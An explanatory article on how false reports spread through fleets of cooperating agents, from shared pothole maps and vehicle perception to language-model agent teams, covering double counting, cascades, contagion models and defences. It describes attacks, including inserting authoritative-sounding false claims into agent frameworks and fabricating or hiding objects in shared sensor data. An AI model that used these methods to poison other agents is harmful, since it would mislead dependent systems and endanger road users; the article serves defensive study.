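# Poisoning of shared world knowledge in fleets of cooperating AI agents

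## What does it mean for a fleet of agents to share knowledge of the world?

A fleet of agents shares knowledge of the world when its members act on what other members observed. An agent is any system that takes in information and acts on it, such as an automated car or a language model that uses software tools. A fleet is a group of agents that act separately but use one another's reports. A report is any claim about the world that one agent passes on, from raw sensor data to a sentence in a database. Many fleets keep their reports in a shared store, which is a map, database or memory that several agents write to and read from.

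An agent that relies on a report usually cannot check it firsthand. One false report can therefore change what many agents do, whether someone planted it or a sensor made an error.

### A pothole on a shared map

In April 2026 two Alphabet companies, the robotaxi operator Waymo and the navigation app Waze, announced a small pilot of this kind. Waze's map depends on reports from its users. Waymo's *Partnering with Waze to help cities patch their potholes* says that potholes detected by the robotaxis appear on this map, where human drivers can confirm or dispute them like any other entry. Waze warns drivers as they approach a pothole, and city and state transport departments get the same data through a free service, Waze for Cities. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Waymo robotaxis are helping cities map potholes. Could Philly be next?* (2026) adds that the warnings also reach drivers through Google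 Maps.

Waymo's cars detect potholes fully automatically. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo is offering to help cities fix their potholes*, lists the sources of data, including cameras, radar, accelerometers and the feedback a car gets when the road tilts or jolts it. Waymo first wanted its cars to slow down for potholes, and later realised that cities could use the data. The pilot began in five metropolitan areas (the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta) with about 500 potholes.

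That number is modest, but Waymo plans to expand its fleet five-fold to 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026).

The pilot is ordinary, benign data sharing, and it separates roles that are easy to confuse. A robotaxi writes the entry, a passing driver checks it, and a road engineer reads it at a desk, perhaps without having seen the street, and decides what to do. Dnistran's *Waymo Teams Up With Waze To Help Cities Fix Potholes Faster* notes that a report does not guarantee a repair.

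### Why fleets share at all

The oldest reason for sharing is that a single vehicle cannot see around obstacles. A car behind a lorry cannot see a pedestrian stepping out in front of the lorry, but a roadside camera or an oncoming car may see the pedestrian clearly. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of some 400 publications, gives obstructed views and limited sensing range as main motives for sharing. A second viewpoint helps most with small, distant or heavily hidden objects.

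Sharing also keeps maps up to date. Many cities learn about potholes from residents' calls to a non-emergency line and from manual inspections, which Waymo says gives them an incomplete picture of their roads. A fleet that already drives those roads can add to that picture as it works.

Another hope is that agents will learn from each other's mistakes. Hawkins reports that a local news crew filmed a Waymo car driving through a water-filled pothole in San Francisco, apparently without slowing. A company spokesman said that such experiences improve the driving technology, and that the improvement then spreads to the whole fleet.

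The benefit of all this in open traffic is less certain than it seems in theory. Hu and colleagues found that researchers still test these systems mostly in simulation, on curated benchmarks and on recorded data.

Their survey also requires more for sharing knowledge than sending messages. The agents have to maintain a common or aligned picture of the scene, so cars that merely broadcast their positions do not qualify. The survey's key question is whether that picture affects what the agents plan. Fleets share knowledge in three main ways, which differ in who may write entries, who checks them, who reads them and how long they last.

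### Agents that tell one another directly

In the first arrangement, vehicles and roadside units broadcast what their sensors detect, and each receiver builds its own picture, with no central store. Engineers call this collaborative perception. They call the combining step fusion, whether the vehicles share raw sensor data, partly processed features or finished lists of objects.

*Collective Perception Service* (2023), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets rules for one version of this. A station broadcasts information about the objects it has detected, including pedestrians, animals and cars that have no radio of their own. The sender needs a certificate that permits this type of message. The receiver must check that the message fits those permissions and discard it otherwise. The standard calls checking whether the information itself is valid optional.

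Any equipped receiver in the area can read the broadcast. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) lists vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and infrastructure among the possible participants.

Entries are short-lived. With the recommended settings, a vehicle considers sending a new message every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, and a packet sent over the standard's usual network protocol can last at most one second. Such short lifetimes suit a moving object, such as a cyclist hidden behind a van, far better than a lasting hazard such as a pothole. However, the receiver can copy the contents of a message into its own database, called a local dynamic map, so a false object may outlast the message that reported it.

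The standard was slow to be deployed on the road. In May 2024, Neumann wrote in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers* that industry did not yet consider this version ready for production.

### Agents that report to a central map

Waze uses the second arrangement, with a wider range of contributors than the pothole pilot suggests. Drivers tap or speak a report, and partner cities can post hazards and mark roads as closed. *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (National Academies, 2025) explains that the map's traffic jams come from users' speeds and locations, which the app collects passively.

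Other drivers do most of the checking. Those who pass the spot can confirm a report or mark it "Not there", and Waze combines their responses with the reporter's track record to rate the report's reliability. The company also limits how often a user can report and temporarily blocks accounts that exceed the limit, according to Waze's *Report road hazards*.

Drivers read the map in the app, and partner agencies receive a data feed that refreshes every two minutes. The possible effect of a false entry depends on its type. According to Waze, a reported hazard warns drivers without changing their routes, whereas a road closure reroutes traffic.

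Entries also last for different lengths of time. A partner can set an end time, and "Not there" responses shorten the life of a driver's report. In a forum thread, *Disappearing hazard entry*, a driver complains of having to enter the same potholes day after day. According to the reply, such hazards disappear after a few hours whether or not anyone responds. Waymo's announcement gives no lifetime for the potholes its cars report, but a report that lasted only a few hours would be of little use to a road crew.

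Copies of a report can remain after the original expires. Rio de Janeiro built a heat map of potholes from 42,000 Waze incident reports, and a report's expiry in the app does not remove it from a city's archive.

### Agents that read and write a lasting memory

The third arrangement is common among agents built on language models. A language model does not by itself retain information from one session to the next, so developers give it an external store, which may hold notes, documents or a log of past tasks. Software searches the store for passages that seem relevant to the current task and adds them to the model's input. When several agents use the same store, a note written by one agent can be added to another's input as background knowledge.

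Hu and colleagues describe an early version of shared knowledge in driving research. Their system, V2X-UniPool, turns data from vehicles and roadside sensors into a pool of written knowledge indexed by time, which a language model uses when planning. They note that tests in which such plans affect the traffic scene are still limited.

The system's designer decides who may write to this kind of memory and who, if anyone, checks the entries. The agents that read it often also write to it, so an agent may read an old note, draw a conclusion from it and save the conclusion as a new note. An entry stays until something deletes or replaces it.

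Suppose a city's software agent saved the sentence "Deep pothole on Fourth Street, keep buses out of the right lane." A second agent might read it a month later while planning a diversion. If a crew had filled the hole in the meantime, the sentence would be false, even though nobody lied and no sensor failed. A date on the entry and a link to the original detection would help.

### False on purpose, false by accident

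Poisoning means deliberately placing false content where agents will take it for knowledge. A faulty agent can give other agents the same false entry without any intent to deceive, for example because its lens is dirty or its software mistakes a patch of wet tar for a hole.

*IPEK* (2026), a proposed method for rating how far vehicles can trust one another, assumes that honest vehicles sometimes misperceive an event and that the chance of error grows with their distance from it. The method therefore has to distinguish honest mistakes from deliberate attacks. The difference matters because a technician can repair a faulty sensor, while an attacker can study the defence and change tactics.

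A reader can judge a report partly by its provenance, which is the record of who first made a claim, on what evidence, and how the claim has changed since. Waze supplies a little provenance by showing the reporter's username on the entry. ETSI's message format can supply more, since it lets a sender link each object to the sensor that detected it.

Corroboration is support for a report from a second source that did not get it from the first. A driver who hits the pothole and confirms the map entry corroborates it, but repeating the entry to a friend after only seeing the pin adds no support. Two Waymo cars that detect the same hole are a harder case. They are separate sources because neither copied the other, but if they run the same detection software, both may mistake the same patch of tar for a hole. A human driver is a better second source because they don't rely on that software.

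In its European standard, ETSI expects that a receiver may be able to identify manipulated or corrupted data if enough independent sources provide sound data. The standard also suggests ways to save radio capacity, some of which give an object lower priority once other stations have recently reported it. That is reasonable on a crowded channel, but it leaves receivers with fewer reports of the same object to compare.

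Sybil identities appear to be separate participants, but one party controls them all. If one person runs ten accounts that confirm a pothole, the confirmations represent only one person's opinion. *IPEK* assumes that each vehicle has one unique identity and uses it, and any method that counts witnesses needs a similar assumption.

### Where the falsehood gets in

Poisoning a fleet's shared knowledge is different from interfering with one agent's sensors. Blinding a car's camera, or feeding false returns to its lidar (a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser pulses), misleads that car about what is in front of it. *A Zero-Knowledge Signature Framework for Efficient Post-Quantum Message Authentication* (2026) distinguishes such interference from threats to the messages between vehicles, and warns that an attacker may combine the two.

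The boundary no longer holds once the misled car passes on what it detected. Its neighbours then receive a false report from a car that is itself a victim. The car is a faulty agent, since it has no intent to deceive, but the person who tampered with it may still be poisoning the fleet's shared knowledge through its reports.

Corrupted training data does its damage earlier, while the model is learning its internal parameters from examples. Bad examples can produce a model that makes the same error everywhere, and the developer has to correct the model because there is no map entry to delete. The lesson from the San Francisco pothole spreads similarly, reaching the other cars as better driving technology rather than as a pin on a map.

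### A valid signature on a false report

Digital signatures are the standard protection for messages between vehicles. The sender's software computes a signature from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message. *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists assurances that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. Both assurances concern the message's authenticity, not whether its contents are true.

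Authenticating messages between agents is worthwhile. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) reports stress tests of messages between aerial vehicles at a density of 50 per square kilometre. In the spoofing test, the system rejected all 166,744 invalid messages with authentication switched on, but accepted 163,874 invalid messages with it switched off. The paper explains that bogus messages do more harm than lost ones because a lost message only removes information, while a bogus one can create a clearance that nobody gave.

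A credential check can catch those messages, but false messages from a sender with genuine credentials are a harder problem. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes the North American system, in which every enrolled vehicle signs its messages using short-lived certificates issued under pseudonyms. An outsider without a certificate cannot get a message past the signature check. But a vehicle that has been hijacked, or has had its sensors tampered with, can send a false position or hazard that passes every cryptographic test. *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) likewise says that cryptography can stop outsiders but cannot by itself stop insiders, who are authorised users of the network.

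The pseudonyms protect drivers from long-term tracking. A valid signature shows a receiver that an enrolled vehicle sent the message, but it doesn't reveal a lasting identity. This makes it harder for receivers to identify vehicles that have sent wrong information before.

A signature is still useful after a signed report turns out to be false. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* notes that a recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, so it provides a reliable first entry in the report's provenance record. However, the signature covers only the original message. If an agent summarises the report in its own words, the summary is a new claim that the original signature does not authenticate.

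## How does one false report become the belief of many agents?

Suppose a car reports, under a valid signature, that fallen scaffolding has blocked Mill Road. The scaffolding is upright, but the car's software has misread a shadow. The report enters a shared map, which gives it a high weight because the car has a good record. A delivery company's routing agent copies the entry into its own database. A city agent reads the same entry and writes "Mill Road closed" in a traffic bulletin, without saying that the report came from a car's camera or when it was made. Another agent later checks the map, the database and the bulletin, finds that all three agree, and sends its vehicles the long way round. As other fleets do the same, fewer drivers pass the scaffolding and see that the road is open.

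Only the first car made a mistake about the street. The rest of the damage occurred because its report was reused and the record of where it came from was lost, which made one observation look like three.

### One report counted three times

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, shows how large the error can be. Suppose that before any reports, Mill Road has a 10% chance of being blocked, or odds of 1 to 9. The car's report is nine times as likely if the road is blocked as if it is clear, so its likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, or a 50% chance that the road is blocked.

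Three independent reports of this quality would multiply the odds by 9 three times:

(1/9) × 9 × 9 × 9 = 81

Odds of 81 to 1 are a probability of about 98.8%, which is correct if three cars each looked at the road. If only one car looked and two databases copied its report, the probability should still be 50%. A dispatcher might send someone to check at 50%, but there seems little reason to at 98.8%.

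Engineers call this mistake double counting. It is harder to notice among vehicles because the repeated information arrives blended into estimates. A car tracking a van combines its own measurements with a neighbour's estimate and broadcasts the result, so the neighbour may get its own information back as if it were new. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two robots that pass estimates back and forth like this as a case of circular reasoning. Suppose each starts with a variance (expected squared error) of 1, and both combine the two estimates at every exchange as if they were independent. The variance they calculate halves each time and reaches 1/32 after five exchanges, though neither robot has taken another measurement.

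*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) simulates this effect on a road. A car and a truck track a white van and exchange estimates as it approaches a junction and turns left. Fusion that ignores the overlap between their estimates works fairly well at first, but later becomes so confident that it gives new measurements too little weight, and the estimated path overshoots the turn. This is one simulated case, although the paper describes it as typical.

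Vehicles' estimates can also share errors when the vehicles exchange no data. If the van brakes without warning, the estimates of every car that predicted steady motion will be wrong at the same time. A list of which vehicles copied from which would not reveal this dependence.

### Covariance intersection

A receiver that knows exactly what information two estimates share can subtract the overlap. Julier, in *Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion*, explains that this works in certain network layouts, such as a tree, where only one path connects any two nodes. In a network with loops, no rule that relies only on local information can both produce the best possible estimate and report its uncertainty accurately.

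Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed covariance intersection in the late 1990s for cases where the overlap is unknown. It combines two estimates x₁ and x₂, whose covariance matrices P₁ and P₂ describe their uncertainty in several dimensions:

P⁻¹ = ω·P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)·P₂⁻¹

x = P·(ω·P₁⁻¹·x₁ + (1 − ω)·P₂⁻¹·x₂)

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the software usually picks the value that makes the result most precise. Ordinary fusion uses the same formulas without the weights, so it adds the information from both estimates in full. The weights in covariance intersection sum to one, so it counts information that both estimates contain only once.

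*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) illustrates the effect with two estimates of a single number, each with variance 1. Fusion that assumes independence gives a variance of 1/2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1. Covariance intersection can still gain precision when the estimates are precise in different directions. Suppose one car's estimate has a variance of 1 along the road and 4 across it, and another's has the reverse. With ω at one half, covariance intersection gives 1.6 in both directions. If the cars' errors really were independent, ordinary fusion would correctly give 0.8, half the variance that covariance intersection gives.

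For probabilities, Julier describes a counterpart called the weighted geometric mean. The software raises each source's probability to a power, with the powers summing to one, then multiplies the results and rescales them. For the three 50% beliefs about Mill Road, this gives 50%. It would also give 50% if three cars had looked at the road separately, when the justified figure is 98.8%. A fleet that always used this rule would never become more confident when equally confident witnesses agreed.

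The method also does not protect against a wrong report. Forsling and colleagues stress that its guarantee holds only if neither input's stated uncertainty is too low. For a single number, the ω that gives the most precise result selects the estimate with the smaller stated variance, so an estimate from a faulty sensor whose stated variance is too small would replace a sound one.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots, where possible, exchange the new part of each measurement instead of a finished estimate, because the new parts overlap less. It recommends covariance intersection only when this is not enough. It also advises comparing actual errors with claimed uncertainty, since a lasting mismatch suggests an overlooked dependence.

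### Copying that is rational

Double counting is a mistake in reasoning, but agents that reason perfectly can also follow one another into an error. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this happens in an informational cascade, where each agent's best choice is to follow the agents before it and ignore its own evidence.

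Their simplest example also applies to a junction where cars arrive one at a time and choose between Mill Road and a detour. Before any evidence, the two routes are equally likely to be the better choice. Each car has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and it can see which way earlier cars turned but not why. The first car follows its clue. The second follows its own clue if that agrees with the first car's turn, and otherwise tosses a coin.

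If the first two cars both took the detour, the third should take it too, even if its own clue favours Mill Road, because the two earlier turns outweigh one clue. The fourth car therefore can't infer the third car's clue from its turn. The fourth car is in the same position as the third, and so is every car after it.

If each driver's clue is 70% accurate, the 1992 formulas give a 25% chance that the queue settles on the wrong road. A lone driver who followed a single clue would be wrong 30% of the time. The queue is therefore only five percentage points more accurate than one driver, even though hundreds of drivers may together hold more than enough evidence to choose correctly.

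The evidence still exists, but the drivers' actions don't reveal it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, contrast this with a setting where each agent can also see its predecessors' clues, so evidence keeps accumulating and agents eventually settle on the correct choice. This is a reason for agents in a fleet to share what their sensors detected along with their decisions.

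Cascades are also fragile. A driver who understands the situation is only about 75% confident after seeing the first two cars take the detour, and no more confident after seeing a thousand, so a little new public evidence can reverse the choice. A driver who mistakes the thousand cars for a thousand independent witnesses would be almost certain, and much harder to correct.

### A model of spread between language-model agents

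Language-model agents copy more literally, since one agent's output often becomes part of the next agent's input. In March 2026, Xie, Zhu and colleagues at the City University of Macau published *From Spark to Fire*, which models how a single false claim spreads this way. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

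The model has four parts:

- The adoption probability sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i holds the claim at round t. Its average over all agents is the coverage.
- The communication matrix A records who reads whom. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 otherwise.
- The transmission rate β is the chance that one adopter persuades one reader in one round.
- The recovery rate δ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim in one round, whether through forgetting, self-correction or an outside check.

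The update rule is:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − Πⱼ(1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it. In the second term, the product Π is the probability that no neighbour persuades agent i, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one does.

While adoption is still rare, the rule simplifies to repeated multiplication by the matrix (1 − δ)I + βA, where I is the identity matrix. Growth then depends on the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If every agent reads exactly k others, the spectral radius is k. Coverage grows early on by a factor of about 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) per round, so the claim spreads if

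β·ρ(A) > δ.

In a fleet of four agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 3. If β is 0.2 and the recovery rate δ is 0.3, then β·ρ(A) is 0.6, twice the recovery rate. One agent starts with the false claim, so coverage is 25%. After one round, that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.7 and each of the others holds it with probability 0.2, so coverage is 32.5%. Coverage reaches 36% after the second round and eventually levels off at about 45%.

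If the same agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only one neighbour, ρ(A) falls to 1 and β·ρ(A) falls to 0.2, which is below δ. Coverage drops to 22.5% after the first round and keeps falling.

### The values that fit

To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds. They ran 20 trials for each network shape. The table gives their best-fit values, and the spectral radii follow from the links listed in the paper's appendix.

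| Network shape | Links | ρ(A) | β | δ | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Hub and four others, both ways | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Layered | One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered with lateral links | Chain plus random return links | 0, or 1 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised | Everyone reads everyone | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The fitted curves follow the data closely, but the test is not very demanding because the fit adjusts two numbers to match four points for each shape. The codeword has no meaning, so an agent that repeats it has copied a string without being persuaded of anything. The near-zero recovery rates are unsurprising because the codeword gives an agent no reason to reject it.

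When fitted to logs of false claims spreading through real tasks, the model had a mean squared error of 0.029. That is a typical miss of about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword.

### An error that travels down a chain

In the experiment, the error reached 92% of the agents in the layered network, although the growth condition predicts that it cannot grow there. The condition fails because the network's links form a one-way chain. Any network without loops has a spectral radius of zero, so the product β·ρ(A) is zero whatever the value of β.

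In a chain of four agents with β at 0.9 and δ at 0.05, where only the first agent starts with the claim, coverage rises from 25% to 46%, 66% and 86% over three rounds, although the condition predicts decline. Coverage does eventually fall, because no agent can pass the claim back to the first one after it recovers. However, a workflow that runs once from planner to reviewer can deliver a wrong result in that single pass.

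The spectral radius measures whether an error can sustain itself by circulating in loops. For a single pass down a chain, it is more useful to calculate the chance that the error reaches the end by multiplying the chances at each link. In the example, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. *Contagion Networks* (2026) models how preferences spread between language models that evaluate work, using such a product for chains and a spectral measure for whole networks.

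Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar threshold for false claims, but they require the network to be irreducible, meaning that every agent can reach every other by some path. A one-way chain does not meet this condition. Xie and colleagues do not state the condition, though they describe their indicator as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

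The random return links in the third network could have fixed the problem. Each had a 30% chance of being included, in a single draw at the start. One link is enough to create a loop and raise the spectral radius to at least 1, but the draw had a 24% chance of including none.

The fitting method also ignores where the codeword started, which is the detail that matters most in a chain. It starts every agent at the same average level of adoption, but the codeword began with one agent at one position.

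### Neighbours that err together

The update rule treats each neighbour's attempt to persuade as independent. But agents in a fleet often run the same model and read the same messages, so they tend to be right or wrong together. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which presents another epidemic-style model, gives shared prompts and model versions as reasons failures cluster, and uses independence only as a baseline.

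Suppose an agent reads two neighbours, each with a 50% chance of holding a false claim, and β, the chance of adopting the claim from one neighbour that holds it, is 0.5. If the neighbours are independent, the agent adopts the claim with probability 44%. If they always agree, the probability is 75% when both hold the claim and zero when neither does, for an average of 37.5%. The averages are close, but a fleet whose neighbours always agree swings between no errors and many, which a curve of average coverage does not show.

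When several neighbours repeat the same claim, the rule also gives each repetition a new chance to persuade the reader, as though the reader were double counting.

The fitted values suggest that extra copies add less than the rule assumes. If β measured only how easily an agent accepts a claim, it should be similar in every network, but it falls from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the network where every agent reads every other. At 0.37, four adopters together persuade a reader 84% of the time, less than the 92% for a single adopter in the chain. Other factors may also explain the drop, such as agents overlooking a codeword in a longer input.

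In a small test, Niu and colleagues connected six copies of the model grok-4.3 in three different ways and gave one copy a false answer. When that copy had two, four and five neighbours, an average of 0.67, 1.33 and 1.67 of them, respectively, adopted the error directly from it. That is one in three each time, so the chance per link did not fall as the network grew denser. But these neighbours had each heard the error from only one agent, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when several agents repeat it.

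In theory, adding links between agents need not make a false report spread faster early on. If each sender has a fixed total amount of influence to divide among its readers, every added reader weakens the sender's other links, and the threshold for spread stays the same at any density. If each link instead has a fixed influence, adding links lowers the threshold and speeds up early spread. Designers therefore need to know which case describes their agents before they cut links to contain errors, especially since those links also carry correct information.

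### Tests on six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then tested six widely used software frameworks for teams of language-model agents. They gave the agent at the entry point a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and tracked which agents relied on it. In five frameworks, every agent eventually did. In the sixth, LangChain, a one-way pipeline, an average of 89% of agents did. The teams had only three or four members, and including a reviewer did not reliably stop the error.

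In CrewAI and LangGraph, the two frameworks built around a central coordinator, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. An error that began with the coordinator reached every agent in both frameworks, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The coordinator filtered out most of the workers' errors, but no agent filtered out the coordinator's errors.

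The paper also argues that errors become harder to correct with time, which it calls consensus inertia. When the researchers intervened at steps 2, 4 and 6, the error had already affected 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of work, respectively. But a later correction has more to fix almost by definition, so these numbers do not measure whether the agents resist correction.

In a separate experiment, the team inserted one false claim into ordinary messages. When stated plainly, the claim corrupted at most about 12% of final results in all settings but one, where it corrupted 47%. When the wording suggested authority or urgency, the share rose to 77–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. The agents evidently gave weight to how official the claim sounded, even though the evidence for it was no better.

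These results also complicate the model, because knowing which agents read which others is not enough to predict how far an error will spread. Within each framework, the communication matrix was the same for both wordings, so β must depend heavily on the claim itself. CrewAI and LangGraph had very different infection rates despite having the same star shape.

### Tracking the lineage of claims

The defence in the same paper restores some of the provenance lost through reuse. Software between the agents splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims, called the lineage graph. It passes on claims that the record supports and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite the message.

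The remaining claims are uncertain, and three modes handle them differently. Speed mode forwards them with a warning label. Balanced mode uses outside evidence to check those from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers. Strict mode checks them all this way.

Averaged over three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim, speed mode kept the error out of the final result in 89% of runs, balanced mode in 93% and strict mode in 94%. Asking agents to review their own messages did so in 32%. Some individual results were lower than these averages, such as 58% for speed mode in LangGraph under one wording. Strict mode used about 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per usable result, compared with 21,000 for speed mode.

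Blocking was essential. When the screening could no longer stop or return a message, protection fell to 3%, almost the same as with no defence. Without message splitting, protection was 40% and varied widely between runs. A rival tool that judged whole messages prevented infection in 79% of runs, but it left a usable, uninfected result in only 11%.

By the paper's growth condition, the defence should not have contained the error. In the LangGraph tests, speed mode cut the fitted β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ fell to zero, so β·ρ(A) was still larger than δ, as it was in every other defended case the paper lists. The error could still grow, but too slowly to get far before the task ended. It would have more time to spread among agents that work for weeks or save claims to a lasting memory.

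The lineage graph is also a shared store that can be poisoned. The small language model that does the first screening wrongly accepted 2.3% of the unsupported claims in a set labelled by people. The software adds every claim it accepts to the confirmed record, so if it accepts a false claim, it can then use that claim to confirm every later restatement of it.

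## What happens when one connected vehicle shares false sensor data?

A connected vehicle that shares false sensor data can make another vehicle detect a car that isn't there, miss one that is, or misjudge where one is. Vehicles may exchange laser measurements or the internal values of a neural network about ten times a second, and a person can't read these as they can the sentences that language-model agents exchange. Researchers have produced all three of these errors in simulation or on recordings from real vehicles, and have made simulated cars brake unnecessarily or too late. No real car crashed in these experiments, and cars on public roads do not yet pool sensor data on a large scale.

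### Raw points, neural features and finished boxes

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, describe what a receiving car perceives with a general formula:

y = g( f(V), f(A), f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ) )

Each connected car processes its sensor data before sharing it. The receiving car combines this shared data with its own sensor data to produce a list of detected objects. An attacker who controls one of the sending cars can replace that car's processed data with false data that still carries a valid signature. This may change the receiver's list even though every other input is honest.

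Systems differ in how they divide the work between f and g, and this determines what a receiver can inspect.

In early fusion, cars share raw data, usually lidar point clouds, and the receiver runs the whole detection program on all the cars' points. The receiver can test the points against the physics of the sensor by checking that the laser angles match the device and that solid objects hide whatever is behind them. However, software that simulates a lidar can produce false points that look natural.

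In intermediate fusion, each car runs the first part of a neural network and shares the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers describing the surroundings. The receiver can check that the numbers lie in the normal range and compare them with its own, but it can't simply read off which objects the map contains or check the numbers against the laws of optics. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* that two networks with the same design and training data can still produce very different feature maps.

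In late fusion, each car detects objects itself and shares a list of boxes that mark them. The receiving car can compare each box with what its own sensors detect. But it can't examine the measurements behind a box, so it can't tell an invented car from a real one in a spot hidden from its sensors.

Most attack research concerns intermediate fusion, which *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) calls the dominant approach. Practical systems lean towards late fusion. *6G-Enabled Cooperative Connected and Automated Mobility* (Boban, Bazzi and colleagues, 2026) considers sharing raw sensor data impractical because vehicle radio networks lack the bandwidth. ETSI's European standard has stations broadcast detected objects, and the cars in *CooperDrive* (2026), a trial with real vehicles, also shared their positions and finished detections. Not all of the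 attack results therefore apply to the systems closest to public use.

### False objects everywhere

Tu and colleagues studied a car that sends a slightly altered feature map to cause as many detection errors as possible, anywhere in the scene. They used lidar recordings from self-driving cars and simulated how the same scenes would look from other vehicles.

The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds real objects and falls when it reports false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is above 0.7.

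| Cars sharing data | All honest | One attacker | One attacker, median fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82 | 8 | 13 |
| 4 | 90 | 52 | 68 |
| 6 | 93 | 76 | 86 |

Having more honest cars helps because their data dilutes the false data. If a receiver averaged the feature maps, an attacker would supply half of the average with two cars but only a sixth with six. Replacing the average inside the network with a median helped further, but it lowered performance by two to three points when four or six honest cars shared data.

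These results assume that the attacker knows the receiver's neural network in full. Without that knowledge, the most effective attack on two cars lowered the score only from 82 to 72. With four cars and one attacker, training the detector on attacked examples kept the score at 90 instead of 52, although three coordinated attackers still reduced it to 75.

Experiments suggest that malicious agents do much more damage than faulty ones, although Hu and colleagues list both as sources of misleading features. In Tu and colleagues' tests, random noise of the same size as the attack had no effect. When Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) corrupted one vehicle's features with much stronger random noise in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, accuracy in their simulation fell by only 0.7 points, from 94.8 to 94.1.

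Unintentional position errors did more harm. When Zhao and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres to the vehicles' positions, accuracy fell from 90 to 85. Real faults may be less random, since a badly mounted sensor could shift every object the same way in every frame.

Zhao and colleagues regard their results as a best case because the simulated roads have many connected vehicles. On one large real corridor, only about 6% of vehicles were connected, so a connected car would have few or no partners for most of its journey. When it does meet one, its situation is closer to the table's first row than to its last. The car would also meet fewer potential attackers.

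### One chosen object

Tu and colleagues' attack is powerful but easy to notice. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues repeated it, the attack added an average of 56 false objects to each frame, many of them off the road or facing the wrong way. When aimed at a chosen location, it succeeded in only 14–22% of cases. It also relied on other cars' data from the same instant, which a real attacker would not receive in time.

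In a paper presented at USENIX Security in August 2024, Zhang and colleagues instead tried to add or hide one chosen object in real time. They assumed that the attacker fully controls one participating car, including its hardware and software, but can't break the encryption or take over all the cars around the victim. The attack on intermediate fusion also requires knowing the detection model, which is plausible if every car runs the same model, because the attacker's car then contains a copy. The attack on early fusion doesn't need the model's internal parameters.

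The paper's introduction mentions 211 traffic scenarios, while its evaluation describes 300 simulated scenarios for adding objects and 300 for hiding them. Each simulated scenario had three to five connected cars and a target within 30 metres of the victim. The attacks succeeded at the following rates:

| What the cars share | Adding a false car | Hiding a real car |
|---|---|---|
| Raw points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
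| Neural features (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished boxes (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The test for adding a car was lenient, since any overlap between a detected box and the chosen location counted as success. An attempt to hide a car succeeded if no detected box overlapped the car's location.

With late fusion, adding a false car is trivial because the attacker only has to report a bounding box. Hiding a real car almost never works, because any honest car that sees it still reports it. An attacker can choose not to report an object that no honest car sees, but the victim is then no worse off than it would be without the attacker's data. Objects were also hard to hide from one intermediate-fusion model whose second stage is similar to late fusion.

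Ordinary disturbances gave limited protection. When the network lost 10% of all messages, the attack's success fell by 10 to 20%, and at least half of that drop was because the attacker's own messages were lost. Small errors in timing and position made little difference.

### Real cars, simulated crashes

The team also collected data at Mcity, a mock town for vehicle testing at the University of Michigan. They equipped three cars with lidar, satellite positioning and radios, and used other vehicles as targets. They staged eight potentially hazardous scenes, including turns at junctions and a car pulling out of a parking space, and recorded five seconds of each.

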